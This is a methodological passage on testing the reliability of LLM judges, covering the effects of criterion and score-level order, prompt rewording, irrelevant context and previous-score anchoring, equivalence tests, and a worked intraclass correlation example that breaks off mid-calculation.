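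In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) looked for anchoring in GPT-4's scores for the SummEval news summaries. In a single output, GPT-4 scored coherence, consistency with the article's facts, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, so the second score added almost no information to the first. Human experts' scores for the same two qualities correlated at only 0.315.

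Anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and correlations tend to be low when one of the scores hardly varies. GPT-4 may also have formed an overall impression of each summary and matched all four scores to it, in which case changing the order would make no difference. This is called a halo effect, and estimates of it can depend heavily on the statistical calibration. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another for the same human raters. Closely correlated scores are a reason to suspect an order effect, but the researcher has to change the order to test for one.

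Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence from first to fourth place in the list of criteria that GPT-3.5 scored. The rank correlation between the model's coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, then 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 in second, third and fourth place. The decline is small and uneven, and these correlations don't show how much the scores themselves changed.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured how a criterion's position in the list affects its score. Six open-weight models scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 news summaries on four, each from 1 to 5. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of the 60 combinations of model, dataset and criterion. The gap between a criterion's mean scores in its best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the model and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80. The models gave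 scores without any explanation, so a judge that writes out its reasoning first might behave differently.

No position produced the highest scores for every model. Qwen3.5-9B scored the stories' engagement 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first and 0.25 below when it came fourth, while other models showed different patterns. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, reports that average clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when clarity came last than when it came earlier. That's less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but the average pools several models and could hide larger shifts in opposite directions, since models can respond differently to the order. Padolsey gives no item counts or margins of error for this test.

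Padolsey also describes a model that gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, and 4 when it scored other criteria as well. Shuffling the criteria can't detect this, because the others are in the prompt whatever their order. A researcher would detect it only by also scoring each criterion in a separate request, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) and *Autorubric* (2026) do by default.

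### Criteria, score levels and candidate answers

A judge's prompt can contain three different orders, and it's easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another:

- The order of the criteria, such as whether the health judge scores accuracy or safety first.
- The order of the score levels, such as whether the rubric describes a 1 first and a 10 last, or the reverse.
- The order of the candidate answers, which exists only in pairwise judging.

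When a rubric describes every score level, picking a score is like answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* rotated the five score levels so that each appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by position would pick each position 20% of the time. On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last level listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first level, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

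The same study found that the order of the score levels, not the criteria, changed which of four answers ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. Many of these changes may be broken ties, because four answers will often tie on a five-point scale if the judge sees the levels in one fixed order at temperature 0, and averaging over ten orders separates them.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) tested the order of score levels and two other features of the rubric. Five judges scored answers from four datasets at temperature 0, and the researchers correlated the judges' scores with GPT-4.1's and, for two datasets, with human scores. Putting the levels in descending or random order changed GPT-4o's correlations by at most about 0.03. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was less stable. On one dataset of 320 answers, its rank correlation with GPT-4.1 fell from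 0.66 to 0.55 with descending levels and to 0.51 with random ones. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals also had small effects on GPT-4o, but the effects on the other judges varied more.

The third feature, a sample answer with a score attached, had the largest effect. When the sample had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other answers scores close to it. Samples with full marks didn't have this effect, and they generally produced the best agreement with people. A researcher who adds one example with a score of 6 to the health judge's prompt may therefore find that the judge gives many other answers a 6.

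Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats such as descending levels, but the evidence for this is weak. Descending levels raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores by about 0.02 on the two datasets that have them, and lowered its correlation with GPT-4.1 by about 0.01 on the other two. Li and colleagues report no repeat runs of the unchanged prompt, so it's hard to know whether differences this small are just run-to-run variation.

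More studies have tested the order of candidate answers than the order of criteria. In the Collective Intelligence Project's tests, eight models together preferred the answer labelled "Response B" about 61% of the time. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models as judges of German hospital documents. Swapping the order of two discharge summaries reversed 17% to 34% of verdicts, depending on the model.

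Telling the judge to ignore the order doesn't reliably help. Padolsey found that with one style of label, an instruction to avoid position bias raised the preference for the second answer by over five percentage points. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, a similar instruction about score levels left the bias almost unchanged.

### Choosing the orders

Five criteria have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, but a researcher can learn nearly as much from a few well-chosen ones as from all of them. In a Latin square, each criterion appears once in every row and once in every column. If each row is one order, five orders are enough to put every criterion in every position once.

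| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accuracy | completeness | safety | clarity | tone |
| 2 | completeness | clarity | accuracy | tone | safety |
| 3 | clarity | tone | completeness | safety | accuracy |
| 4 | tone | safety | clarity | accuracy | completeness |
| 5 | safety | accuracy | tone | completeness | clarity |

A simpler way to make a Latin square is to start from one order and keep moving the first criterion to the end. However, if completeness starts right after accuracy, it stays there in four of the five orders. If the accuracy score pulls the completeness score towards it, that bias can occur in all four.

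Five orders can't fully balance which criterion comes before which, because accuracy can't come before safety in exactly half of them. Adding the reverse of each order fixes this and brings the total to ten. Across the table's five orders and their reverses, every criterion comes before every other in half of the orders, and directly after every other in exactly two. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* instead used simple rotations and their reverses. That also balances positions and which criterion comes earlier, but each criterion only ever has the same two neighbours.

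The judge should return its scores in the order the rubric lists the criteria, and the program should match scores to criteria by name. A program that assumes the first number is always accuracy will assign scores to the wrong criteria and create a large but false order effect. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and the researcher records the order used in each request.

There are two main ways to assign orders to replies. One draws a new random order for each reply, which needs no extra requests. With 200 replies and five criteria, each criterion lands in each position about 40 times, so the researcher can estimate its mean score in each position. But each position has a different set of replies, and differences in their quality add noise to the comparison. If safety scores have an SD of 2 points across replies, the difference between two positions has a standard error of about 0.45,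 so the researcher could easily miss a half-point order effect. The researcher also can't measure how much the order changes any one reply's score.

The other design scores every item under every chosen order. Fifty replies under ten orders take 500 requests. Each reply is compared with itself, so differences in quality between replies cancel out. With repeat noise of 0.60 points, the standard error of the difference between two positions falls to about 0.09, or somewhat more if the order affects some replies differently. The researcher can also see the spread of each reply's scores and compare the rankings that different orders produce.

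It makes sense to score a sample of about 50 items under all ten orders to measure the effect of order, and then use random orders in the main study. When the study compares two chatbots, both replies to a question should be scored with the criteria in the same order, so that any shift common to both scores cancels out.

For the main study, random orders seem as good as balanced ones. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* averaged scores over balanced and random sets of criterion orders, and the two averages' correlations with human scores were never more than 0.02 apart. Balanced orders did clearly better than the same number of requests with one fixed order in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset. A few orders may be enough. For score levels, averaging over three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, five gave 87%, and repeating one fixed order ten times gave 8%.

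### Analysing the scores

The simplest result to report is each criterion's mean score at each position. Suppose the health judge's safety scores average 6.4 when safety comes first, then 6.2, 6.0, 5.8, and 5.6 when it comes last. A Friedman test can check whether a pattern like this is more than chance by ranking each reply's scores across the positions and testing whether some positions consistently rank higher. With enough replies, even a trivial shift will be statistically significant, so the size of the shift in points matters more.

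The second result is how much each reply's score varies across orders, beyond what repeat noise would produce anyway:

order spread = √(variance across orders − variance across identical repeats)

The researcher averages both variances over all the replies before subtracting, because ten scores give only a rough estimate for any one reply. If the SD across orders is 0.90 and the SD across identical repeats is 0.60, the SD due to order alone is √(0.81 − 0.36) = 0.67 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the data show no order effect beyond the noise.

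In this example, the decline from 6.4 to 5.6 would by itself produce a spread of only about 0.28, so most of the order effect varies from reply to reply. Putting tone first may raise one reply's safety score and lower another's. A researcher who looked only at the mean scores by position would miss this variation and underestimate the order effect.

The researcher then calculates the rank correlation between the replies' scores under different orders and compares it with the correlation between two identical batches, as in a temperature sweep.

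Finally, the researcher repeats the study's main comparison under each order. If chatbot A leads chatbot B on safety by 0.3 to 0.6 points under all ten orders, the finding doesn't depend on the order. If B leads under three of them, a study that used only one order could have reached either conclusion. A shift that affects both chatbots equally doesn't change the comparison, but it would affect a claim that A's replies average at least 6 for safety.

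As with repeat noise, many individual results can change while the overall conclusion holds. Pakull and colleagues show this for a different change, replacing a panel of clinicians with an LLM judge. The winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons between discharge summaries. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary 84.6% of the time and the judge preferred it 66.3% of the time, so human writing still won, but by a much smaller margin. When judges scored single documents, 57.2% of the scores differed from the panel's. That much disagreement is perhaps acceptable when choosing between two systems, but not when relying on the verdict for a particular patient's document.

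If safety always comes last, every safety score in the example is about 0.4 points lower than the average over positions, and scoring more replies won't change that. With random orders, the effects of position cancel out in the average of many replies, but a single score still depends on the order it happened to get. Its total noise is 0.90 points, compared with 0.60 from repeats alone, while the average over 200 replies has noise of only about 0.06. With a fixed order, a reply's score would vary less between repeats but would still include the error from position. Someone deciding whether one particular reply is safe should therefore average its scores over several orders.

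This may explain why two studies reached different conclusions about random order. Li and colleagues advise against randomising the order of score levels because it lowered the rank correlation with human scores in seven of their ten comparisons. They didn't average over orders, so each score still contained noise from the random order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* averaged scores over ten random orders and found that these worked about as well as balanced orders.

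### Rewording and reformatting the prompt

The researcher can test other arbitrary features of the prompt by replacing the ten orders with several wordings or layouts and analysing the scores in the same way. Even in the simple judgements Yagubyan studied, a reworded template changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) has the clearest design for separating the effect of wording from the variation between identical requests. The judge receives each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded version. The effect of rewording is the agreement between the two versions minus the agreement between identical requests. If a judge gives the same answer to 95% of identical requests and 88% of reworded ones, rewording lowers agreement by seven percentage points.

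The study tested 25 judges on 880 items. Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the loss was about three times as large for rating coherence from 1 to 5 as for the next worst task. The other three tasks asked for a choice between two options. A five-point scale offers more ways to disagree, but coherence still had the largest loss when its scale was reduced to two values. A judge that gives scores from 1 to 10 is probably at least as sensitive to rewording.

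Their subtraction can make a noisy judge look robust. If a judge already gives different answers to identical requests, changing the wording can't lower its agreement much further. They therefore draw conclusions only where agreement between identical requests is at least 90%. They also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark. Among other faults, one of its templates swapped the meanings of the two answers, which made every judge look less stable than it was. It's worth having someone check that the new wording means the same as the original.

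Paraphrasing a prompt can change its meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a range of judging tasks, using an original prompt and four paraphrases for each task. In one prompt, the judge had to decide whether a response was "understandable", and in another, whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation could meet the first criterion and fail the second. People who compared the prompts rated their similarity in meaning at 76 out of 100 on average, so some of the changes in the judges' answers may reflect differences in meaning.

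Still, the changes were large. At a temperature close to 0, agreement between five identical runs was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged about 0.40. It was highest, at 0.69, for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence, and only 0.28 for scoring open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Fleiss' kappa counts a change from 7 to 8 as the same disagreement as a change from 1 to 10, so it can make judges with long scales look less stable than they are. At a temperature of 0.7, agreement between five identical runs was 0.39, so the baseline has to use the same temperature as the test.

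Subasic and colleagues also conclude that LLM judges are less stable than people who follow the same paraphrases. They report a kappa of 0.80 for people, but they rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1. Unless they also rescaled the judges' figures, the comparison unfairly favours people.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* takes a more elaborate approach, borrowed from school exams. Item response theory treats a student's answers as evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly. Here the hidden quantity is the quality of a text, and each version of the prompt acts like a different exam question. For text j and prompt version p, the model is:

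probability of a score of k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk)))

θ_j is the text's hidden quality, which is the same for every prompt. β_pk is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring at least k, and α_p is how sharply that prompt separates better texts from worse ones. Suppose α is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. A text of quality 1 then has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If rewording the prompt raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%, although the text hasn't changed.

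The study measures stability across the original prompt and its variants with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. For each version, it groups the texts by score, calculates the variance of hidden quality within each group, and averages these variances. It then divides the standard deviation of these averages across versions by their mean. The result, C_V, is 0 if the average variance is the same for every version, and the study accepts values up to 0.10. A second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that reflects differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and should be at least 0.70.

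None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. For text, C_V was mostly below 0.30, but GPT-4o-mini reached 0.92 for the factual consistency of summaries. For images it ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. The study concludes that more detailed instructions make judges more stable, and recommends them in its summary for general readers. For GPT-4o's scores of how natural a dialogue sounded, more detailed instructions lowered C_V from 0.28 to 0.10, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.01. But for GPT-4o-mini, the same two changes raised it from 0.11 to 0.21 and then to 0.47.

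C_V also does not detect a uniform shift in scores, which is one of the most important ways scores can change. If a new wording lowered every score by exactly one point, the same texts would still be grouped under different numbers. The variances within the groups would be identical, and C_V would be 0. A researcher who uses this method still needs to compare the mean scores.

Those means can differ a lot. In one of Padolsey's tests, a judge's average sexism rating for the same text was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 3.17 when the scale used letters from A to E. Padolsey suggests that models associate higher numbers with better quality, which would be a problem whenever a high score means something bad. The health judge's safety criterion avoids this problem as long as 10 means safe.

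Some prompt changes add information, so they aren't perturbations. Pakull and colleagues compared a basic prompt with one that added the detailed rules used to train the human raters and one that added examples of scored documents. For scores on single documents, the rules increased every model's average error against the clinicians. The examples reduced it for three models and slightly increased it for another. Neither addition improved any model's results in all three of the study's judging formats. Pakull and colleagues suggest that explicit rules override a model's existing understanding of words like "thorough", but they didn't test this explanation.

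They also ran every judgement three times with different random seeds. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.03 for two Qwen models that don't reason before answering and 0.29 for gpt-oss-120b, which does. Each model ran at its developer's recommended settings, so differences in temperature may explain part of the gap. Adding examples to the prompt brought gpt-oss-120b's scores closer to the clinicians' but raised its standard deviation between runs to 0.36. A prompt change can therefore make a judge more accurate but less repeatable, and repeat noise measured with the old prompt no longer applies.

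## Adding irrelevant context to the prompt

A judge's prompt often contains more than the question, the reply and the rubric. The program that builds it may include the chatbot's name, a note that the reply is a second draft, or the first draft's score. None of this changes how accurate the ibuprofen reply is. The researcher tests whether it changes the accuracy score by having the judge score each reply with and without the extra text and comparing the scores.

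### What to add

It's worth testing four kinds of text, because a shift in the scores would suggest something different for each.

| Added text | Example for the health judge | What a shift suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prose | A paragraph about gardening | General distraction |
| Meaningless strings | Made-up words such as "vopra lirt quen" | General distraction that no meaning in the text can explain |
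| Details about the author or source | "Written by a professor of medicine" | Reputation affects the score |
| Earlier scores or revision history | "Second draft. Previous score: 3" | An earlier verdict affects the new one |

Seemingly unrelated prose can accidentally be relevant to an item. For example, a paragraph about hot weather might matter if the item involves someone who takes blood-pressure tablets. Meaningless strings avoid this problem but are less like real prompt text, so it makes sense to use both.

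The researcher can usually predict which way the other two kinds will shift scores. If the judge treats a label as evidence of quality, "expert" should raise scores more than "unknown". *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels answers as the work of an expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown author, or dates them to 1950 or 2025. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) adds a sentence saying that the response has been carefully revised.

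### Length, placement and controls

The irrelevant text should be outside the reply, under its own heading, or the judge will score it as part of the reply. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) appends a paragraph about an assistant's love of pasta and Japanese ice cream to the reply. A reply about ibuprofen that ends with a paragraph about ice cream is less clear, so a judge is right to lower its clarity score.

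The researcher also has to choose whether to put the irrelevant text before or after the reply. Most language models process text from left to right, so text before the reply can affect how the model processes the reply, while text after it can affect only what comes later, including the score. Testing both positions shows whether position matters for a particular judge.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put made-up words before exam questions and found that even ten tokens changed how often models answered some questions correctly. Longer text generally had larger effects and affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 and 100 tokens correlated at 0.59, but those caused by 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08. Because a short insertion's effect is a poor predictor of a long one's, it is better to test insertions of the lengths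 that real prompts might contain.

A single insertion might have an unusual effect. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) observes that ordinary significance tests often detect a change after a meaningless edit to a question, and proposes testing against a set of such edits. It seems sensible to use at least five texts of each kind. If only one of them shifts the scores, the researcher can check that text for something peculiar before concluding that the judge is sensitive to irrelevant context.

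If the added text contains a cue, such as a famous name, the test needs a control with text of the same length and form but without the cue. In *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, Camuffo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the same two business descriptions 20 times per condition and asked it, as an investor, which business was more likely to succeed. In one condition, the prompt added that Peter Thiel "backs this model", and in another it named Elon Musk. The control named Saeid Kazemi, whom they treat as unknown. The two famous names had almost the same effect, each shifting GPT-4o's choices by about 13 percentage points compared with the control. The three sentences are nearly identical, so the extra text alone can't explain the difference.

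However, all these results come from one pair of descriptions. Twenty repeats show how GPT-4o responds to that pair, but not how much a famous backer would matter for other businesses.

### Who decides that the text is irrelevant

Support from a famous investor might make a business more likely to succeed, because it brings money and contacts. If so, GPT-4o was right to take it into account. But it would be irrelevant to judging which description is better written.

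The largest shift reported by Camuffo and colleagues raises the same problem. GPT-4o's choices moved by 85 percentage points when its assigned role changed from the company's founder to an environmental activist. The researchers attribute shifts of this size to "minor design choices", but a role is an instruction about how to judge. A founder and an activist should sometimes disagree, so this result shouldn't count as a failure to ignore irrelevant context.

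As with the sympathetic opening line mentioned earlier, relevance also depends on the criterion. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a scoring system that combines GPT-5 models with a regression. It scores students' answers about how they would handle difficult situations, on a scale from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan appended four kinds of text to 545 answers and scored them again:

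- A sentence naming the skill that the question tests changed the mean score from 3.11 to 3.09.
- A summary of the situation made the answers 77% longer on average, but the mean was 3.12.
- A second copy of the student's own answer lowered the mean to 2.82.
- A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental approach raised it to 3.28.

They group all four under "meaningless text", though they acknowledge that the stock sentence has meaning. On a question about teamwork, a promise to be respectful is arguably part of a good answer, even if the student memorised it. They also treat spelling as irrelevant because the test measures personal and professional skills, although it would be relevant in a writing test.

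Text from outside the item can even help a judge. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models rate answers known to be right or wrong on a scale from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A test that counted every shift as an error would penalise these improvements.

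For the health judge, "the patient gardens at weekends" is fine to add, but "the patient has kidney disease" changes how safe the ibuprofen reply is. People who know the subject should decide which additions are irrelevant. Asking the judge model to decide would be circular, since the test is meant to find out whether it can tell relevant context from irrelevant context. Chen and colleagues had human annotators, not a model, determine what their edits changed, and set a minimum agreement of 0.75 in advance. People can disagree even about whether padding is neutral, so it's best to drop any insertion they disagree on.

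### Earlier scores in the prompt

Some systems ask a chatbot to revise a reply until the judge's score is high enough. The previous score can easily stay in the prompt when the judge scores the next draft. Anchoring could then pull the new score towards the old one, just as it may pull one criterion's score towards another's.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of irrelevant context on eight models, using 20 fixed texts including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. One version of the prompt had no extra information, a second described the text as a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and a random previous score between 0 and 3.99. They sent every version of the prompt to each model 100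 times per text at each of four temperatures, and 185,271 of the 192,000 requests returned a valid score.

The third version of the prompt lowered the average scores of seven of the eight judges by more than chance would explain, compared with the prompt without extra information. Scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Acceptance rates fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Temperature made little difference.

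The large number of requests makes these results look more precise than they are. Each text's mean score is measured very precisely, but there are only 20 texts, and the effect varied between them. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in Claude's scores therefore runs from 0.25 to 1.14 points. A researcher with a fixed budget would learn more by adding texts than by scoring the same ones hundreds of times.

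It's also unclear how much of the fall is due to anchoring. Every previous score was below the pass mark, so each one implied that an earlier judge had rejected the text. If the judges reacted to the rejection, previous scores of 1 and 3.9 should have about the same effect, whereas with anchoring the 1 should pull the new score down further.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on two texts and got different results. For a piece of creative writing, the mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included a previous score. The probability that the new score began with a 4 barely depended on whether the previous score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. This seems to favour the rejection explanation, but the measure covers only the first digit, so the decimal part could still have followed the previous score. For a summary, the result looks much more like anchoring. Each extra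 point in the previous score raised the new one by about 0.27, which implies a new score of roughly 3.4 after a 1.0 and 4.2 after a 3.9, compared with 4.25 when the prompt gave no previous score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a matched prompt with an irrelevant number. For the health judge, the researcher could compare four prompts: one with no extra line, one with "Ticket number: 3", one with "Previous score: 3" and one with "Previous score: 9". A difference in scores between the first two prompts would show the effect of adding a line with a number. A difference between the second and third would come from presenting the number as a score. If the judge scores higher after a previous score of 9 than after a previous score of 3, the value of the number matters too.

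Telling the judge to ignore the extra information had mixed results. For the summary, adding a previous score to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points without a warning (from 4.25 to 3.82) and by 0.46 with one (from 4.50 to 4.04). The warning raised scores both with and without the extra information, so looking only at the increase from 3.82 to 4.04 would wrongly suggest that it had worked. Each version of the rubric prompt therefore needs its own comparison with and without the insertion. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points.

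The warning worked better in a second experiment, where GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories of compliance. Without the warning, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label for each message. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. Without the warning, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly. Some of those answers might have changed even if the same prompt had been run again, which the experiment didn't test.

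### When the average hides the changes

Suppose adding irrelevant context raises 15 of 100 scores by one point and lowers another 15 by one point. The mean stays the same, so a researcher who reports only the mean would miss that 30 scores changed.

However, all 30 changes may be random variation between repeated requests. For the reply in the earlier temperature table, two identical requests at temperature 1 would give different scores 54% of the time. The researcher should therefore score every reply at least twice without the insertion and count how many scores change. If 28 of 100 change, the insertion has added little, but if only five do, it probably caused most of the 30 changes.

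Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in question answering rather than judging. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times alone and twice after each of ten different texts, which consisted of about 10,000 tokens of made-up words. For every question, they calculated how much the added text changed the share of correct answers. They reported the mean change, the mean absolute change, and the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions.

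GPT-4.1's accuracy on one set of multiple-choice questions was 78.0%, and adding irrelevant context changed it by 0.0 percentage points on average. But the mean absolute change per question was 4.3 points, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. Mistral Large 3's average accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell by only 3.0 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53.2. A small Gemini model had the largest mean absolute change, 13.6 points, but its overall accuracy also rose by 8.5 points, so the effect was less hidden.

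These figures already include a correction for repeat noise. Any study that uses absolute changes needs one, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative noise from cancelling out in the average. If the health judge scores each reply ten times with an insertion and ten times without, and its repeat noise is 0.60 points, the two means will differ by about 0.21 points on average even if the insertion has no effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated this amount by drawing random groups from the answers without added text, treating some groups as if they had it, and repeating the calculation. They then subtracted the result from the observed change. This tends to understate real effects, because noise adds less to the absolute change when the real effect is large than when there is none.

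The added text affected different questions in different models. On the multiple-choice questions, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 across pairs of models. It would therefore be risky to remove the replies whose scores changed under one judge and assume that another judge will be stable on the rest. Questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time without added text were somewhat more likely to be affected, which suggests first checking the replies whose scores vary most when the same prompt is repeated.

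Reasoning step by step also reduced GPT-4.1's average change on the multiple-choice questions, from 4.3 to 1.3 points. A judge that writes an explanation before its score may likewise be less sensitive to meaningless text. But in Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, step-by-step analysis made GPT-4.1 more sensitive to a previous score, so testing one kind of insertion doesn't show how a judge will respond to others.

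Averaging ratings over several judges can also hide changes. Guerra and colleagues had six judges rate the same answers with and without six replies attributed to other people in the prompt. One judge gave higher ratings when all six replies were correct and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Four judges did the opposite, and one barely changed. Averaging their ratings would have made the effect look smaller than it was for most of the judges.

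### Testing whether the shift is small enough

A small or noisy test can easily miss a large shift in the judge's mean score after an insertion, so the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the judge is stable. Researchers often conclude that it does. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

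An equivalence test instead asks whether the data rule out a shift large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, which is the smallest shift that would matter. One test then checks whether the data rule out a rise as large as the margin, and another checks for an equally large fall. If both are significant at the 5% level, the judge passes. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. For scores of the same replies with and without an insertion, the interval is:

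mean shift ± t × (SD of the shifts / √number of replies)

Suppose a researcher will treat a half-point difference between chatbots as meaningful, and so sets a margin of 0.3 points. An insertion raises the scores of 50 replies by 0.10 points on average, and the shifts have an SD of 1.2. With t at about 1.68, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.38. The shift isn't statistically significant, but the interval includes shifts larger than 0.3, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 replies and the same mean and SD, t would be about 1.65 and the interval would run from −0.04 to 0.24. That is within the margin, so the judge would pass.

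Each reply should count only once in this calculation. A researcher who uses five insertions should first average the five shifts for each reply. Treating 50 replies and five insertions as 250 independent results would make the interval too narrow.

To have an 80% chance of passing when the true mean shift is zero, the test needs about 8.6 × (SD / margin)² replies by Lakens's formula, or 137 in this example. Halving the margin to 0.15 would require four times as many.

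Lakens suggests that researchers who have no other basis for a margin can use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This is a poor rule for testing a judge, because the smallest studies would get the most lenient margins. It's better to base the margin on the differences the researchers want to interpret.

Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins afterwards, by finding the narrowest one that each result would pass. It rightly says that these margins only show which effects the data exclude and don't establish equivalence. In one comparison with a sample of 20, the estimated shift was 0.06 SDs, but the data couldn't exclude shifts smaller than 0.26 SDs. Walsh and Ivan's larger sample gave a much more precise estimate. Their 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding a summary of the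 situation excludes shifts of more than about 0.1 points in either direction, so the result would have passed a margin of 0.2 points if they had set one beforehand.

The opposite mistake is to fail a judge over a shift that is statistically significant but trivial. Two different prompts will almost never produce exactly the same distribution of answers, so Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether rewording lowered agreement by more than 0.02, rather than whether it had any effect. A shift can be significantly different from zero and still pass an equivalence test, in which case the researcher should report both results.

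A passing result applies only to the judge and criterion tested. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations to test whether sets of exam questions, some of them written by AI, were equivalent. In one analysis, an OpenAI judge found the sets equivalent for accuracy, but a Gemini judge didn't.

A judge can also pass the equivalence test for its mean score when the insertion raises some replies' scores and lowers others, because these changes cancel out in the mean. In the example with 200 replies, the shifts had an SD of 1.2 points. If the judge scored each reply once with the insertion and once without, repeat noise of 0.60 points would by itself produce an SD of about 0.85. Subtracting the variances leaves an SD of √(1.44 − 0.72), or about 0.85 points, for the insertion's effect. The judge therefore passes even though the insertion typically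 moves a reply's score by most of a point.

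## Calculating the intraclass correlation between models

The checks so far all use the same judge model. Giving the same prompt and items to a different model is a bigger change. The usual summary of agreement between models is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It has several versions, and the same table of scores can give 0.96 with one and 0.67 with another. A small example worked by hand shows why they differ.

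### From scores to mean squares

The calculation needs a table with a row for each item and a column for each judge, and every judge has to score every item. Each criterion gets its own table. Suppose models A, B and C score six of the chatbot's answers for accuracy:

| Answer | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6.33 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.00 |
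| 5 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8.67 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9.00 |
| Mean | 6.50 | 5.83 | 8.17 | 6.83 |

The judges put the answers in almost the same order, but C's scores average 1.67 points higher than A's and 2.33 points higher than B's. A two-way analysis of variance measures these two features separately.

The researcher first subtracts the overall mean, 6.83, from each of the 18 scores, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives 66.50. Doing the same with the six answer means, and multiplying by 3 because each mean covers three scores, gives 47.83, the variation that comes from differences between answers. Repeating this with the three judge means, and multiplying by 6, gives 17.33 for differences in severity. The remaining variation, about 1.33, is the residual variation, which neither the answer nor the judge's severity explains. For example, answer 1 has a mean of 4.33 and C scores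 1.33 above the overall mean on average, so we would expect C to give it 5.67. C gave it a 6, which leaves a residual of 0.33.

Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square. With n items and k judges:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 47.83 | n − 1 = 5 | MSI = 9.567 |
| Judges | 17.33 | k − 1 = 2 | MSJ = 8.667 |
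| Residual | 1.33 | (n − 1)(k − 1) = 10 | MSE = 0.133 |

The mean squares for items and judges also contain some residual variation. Removing it gives the three variances that matter:

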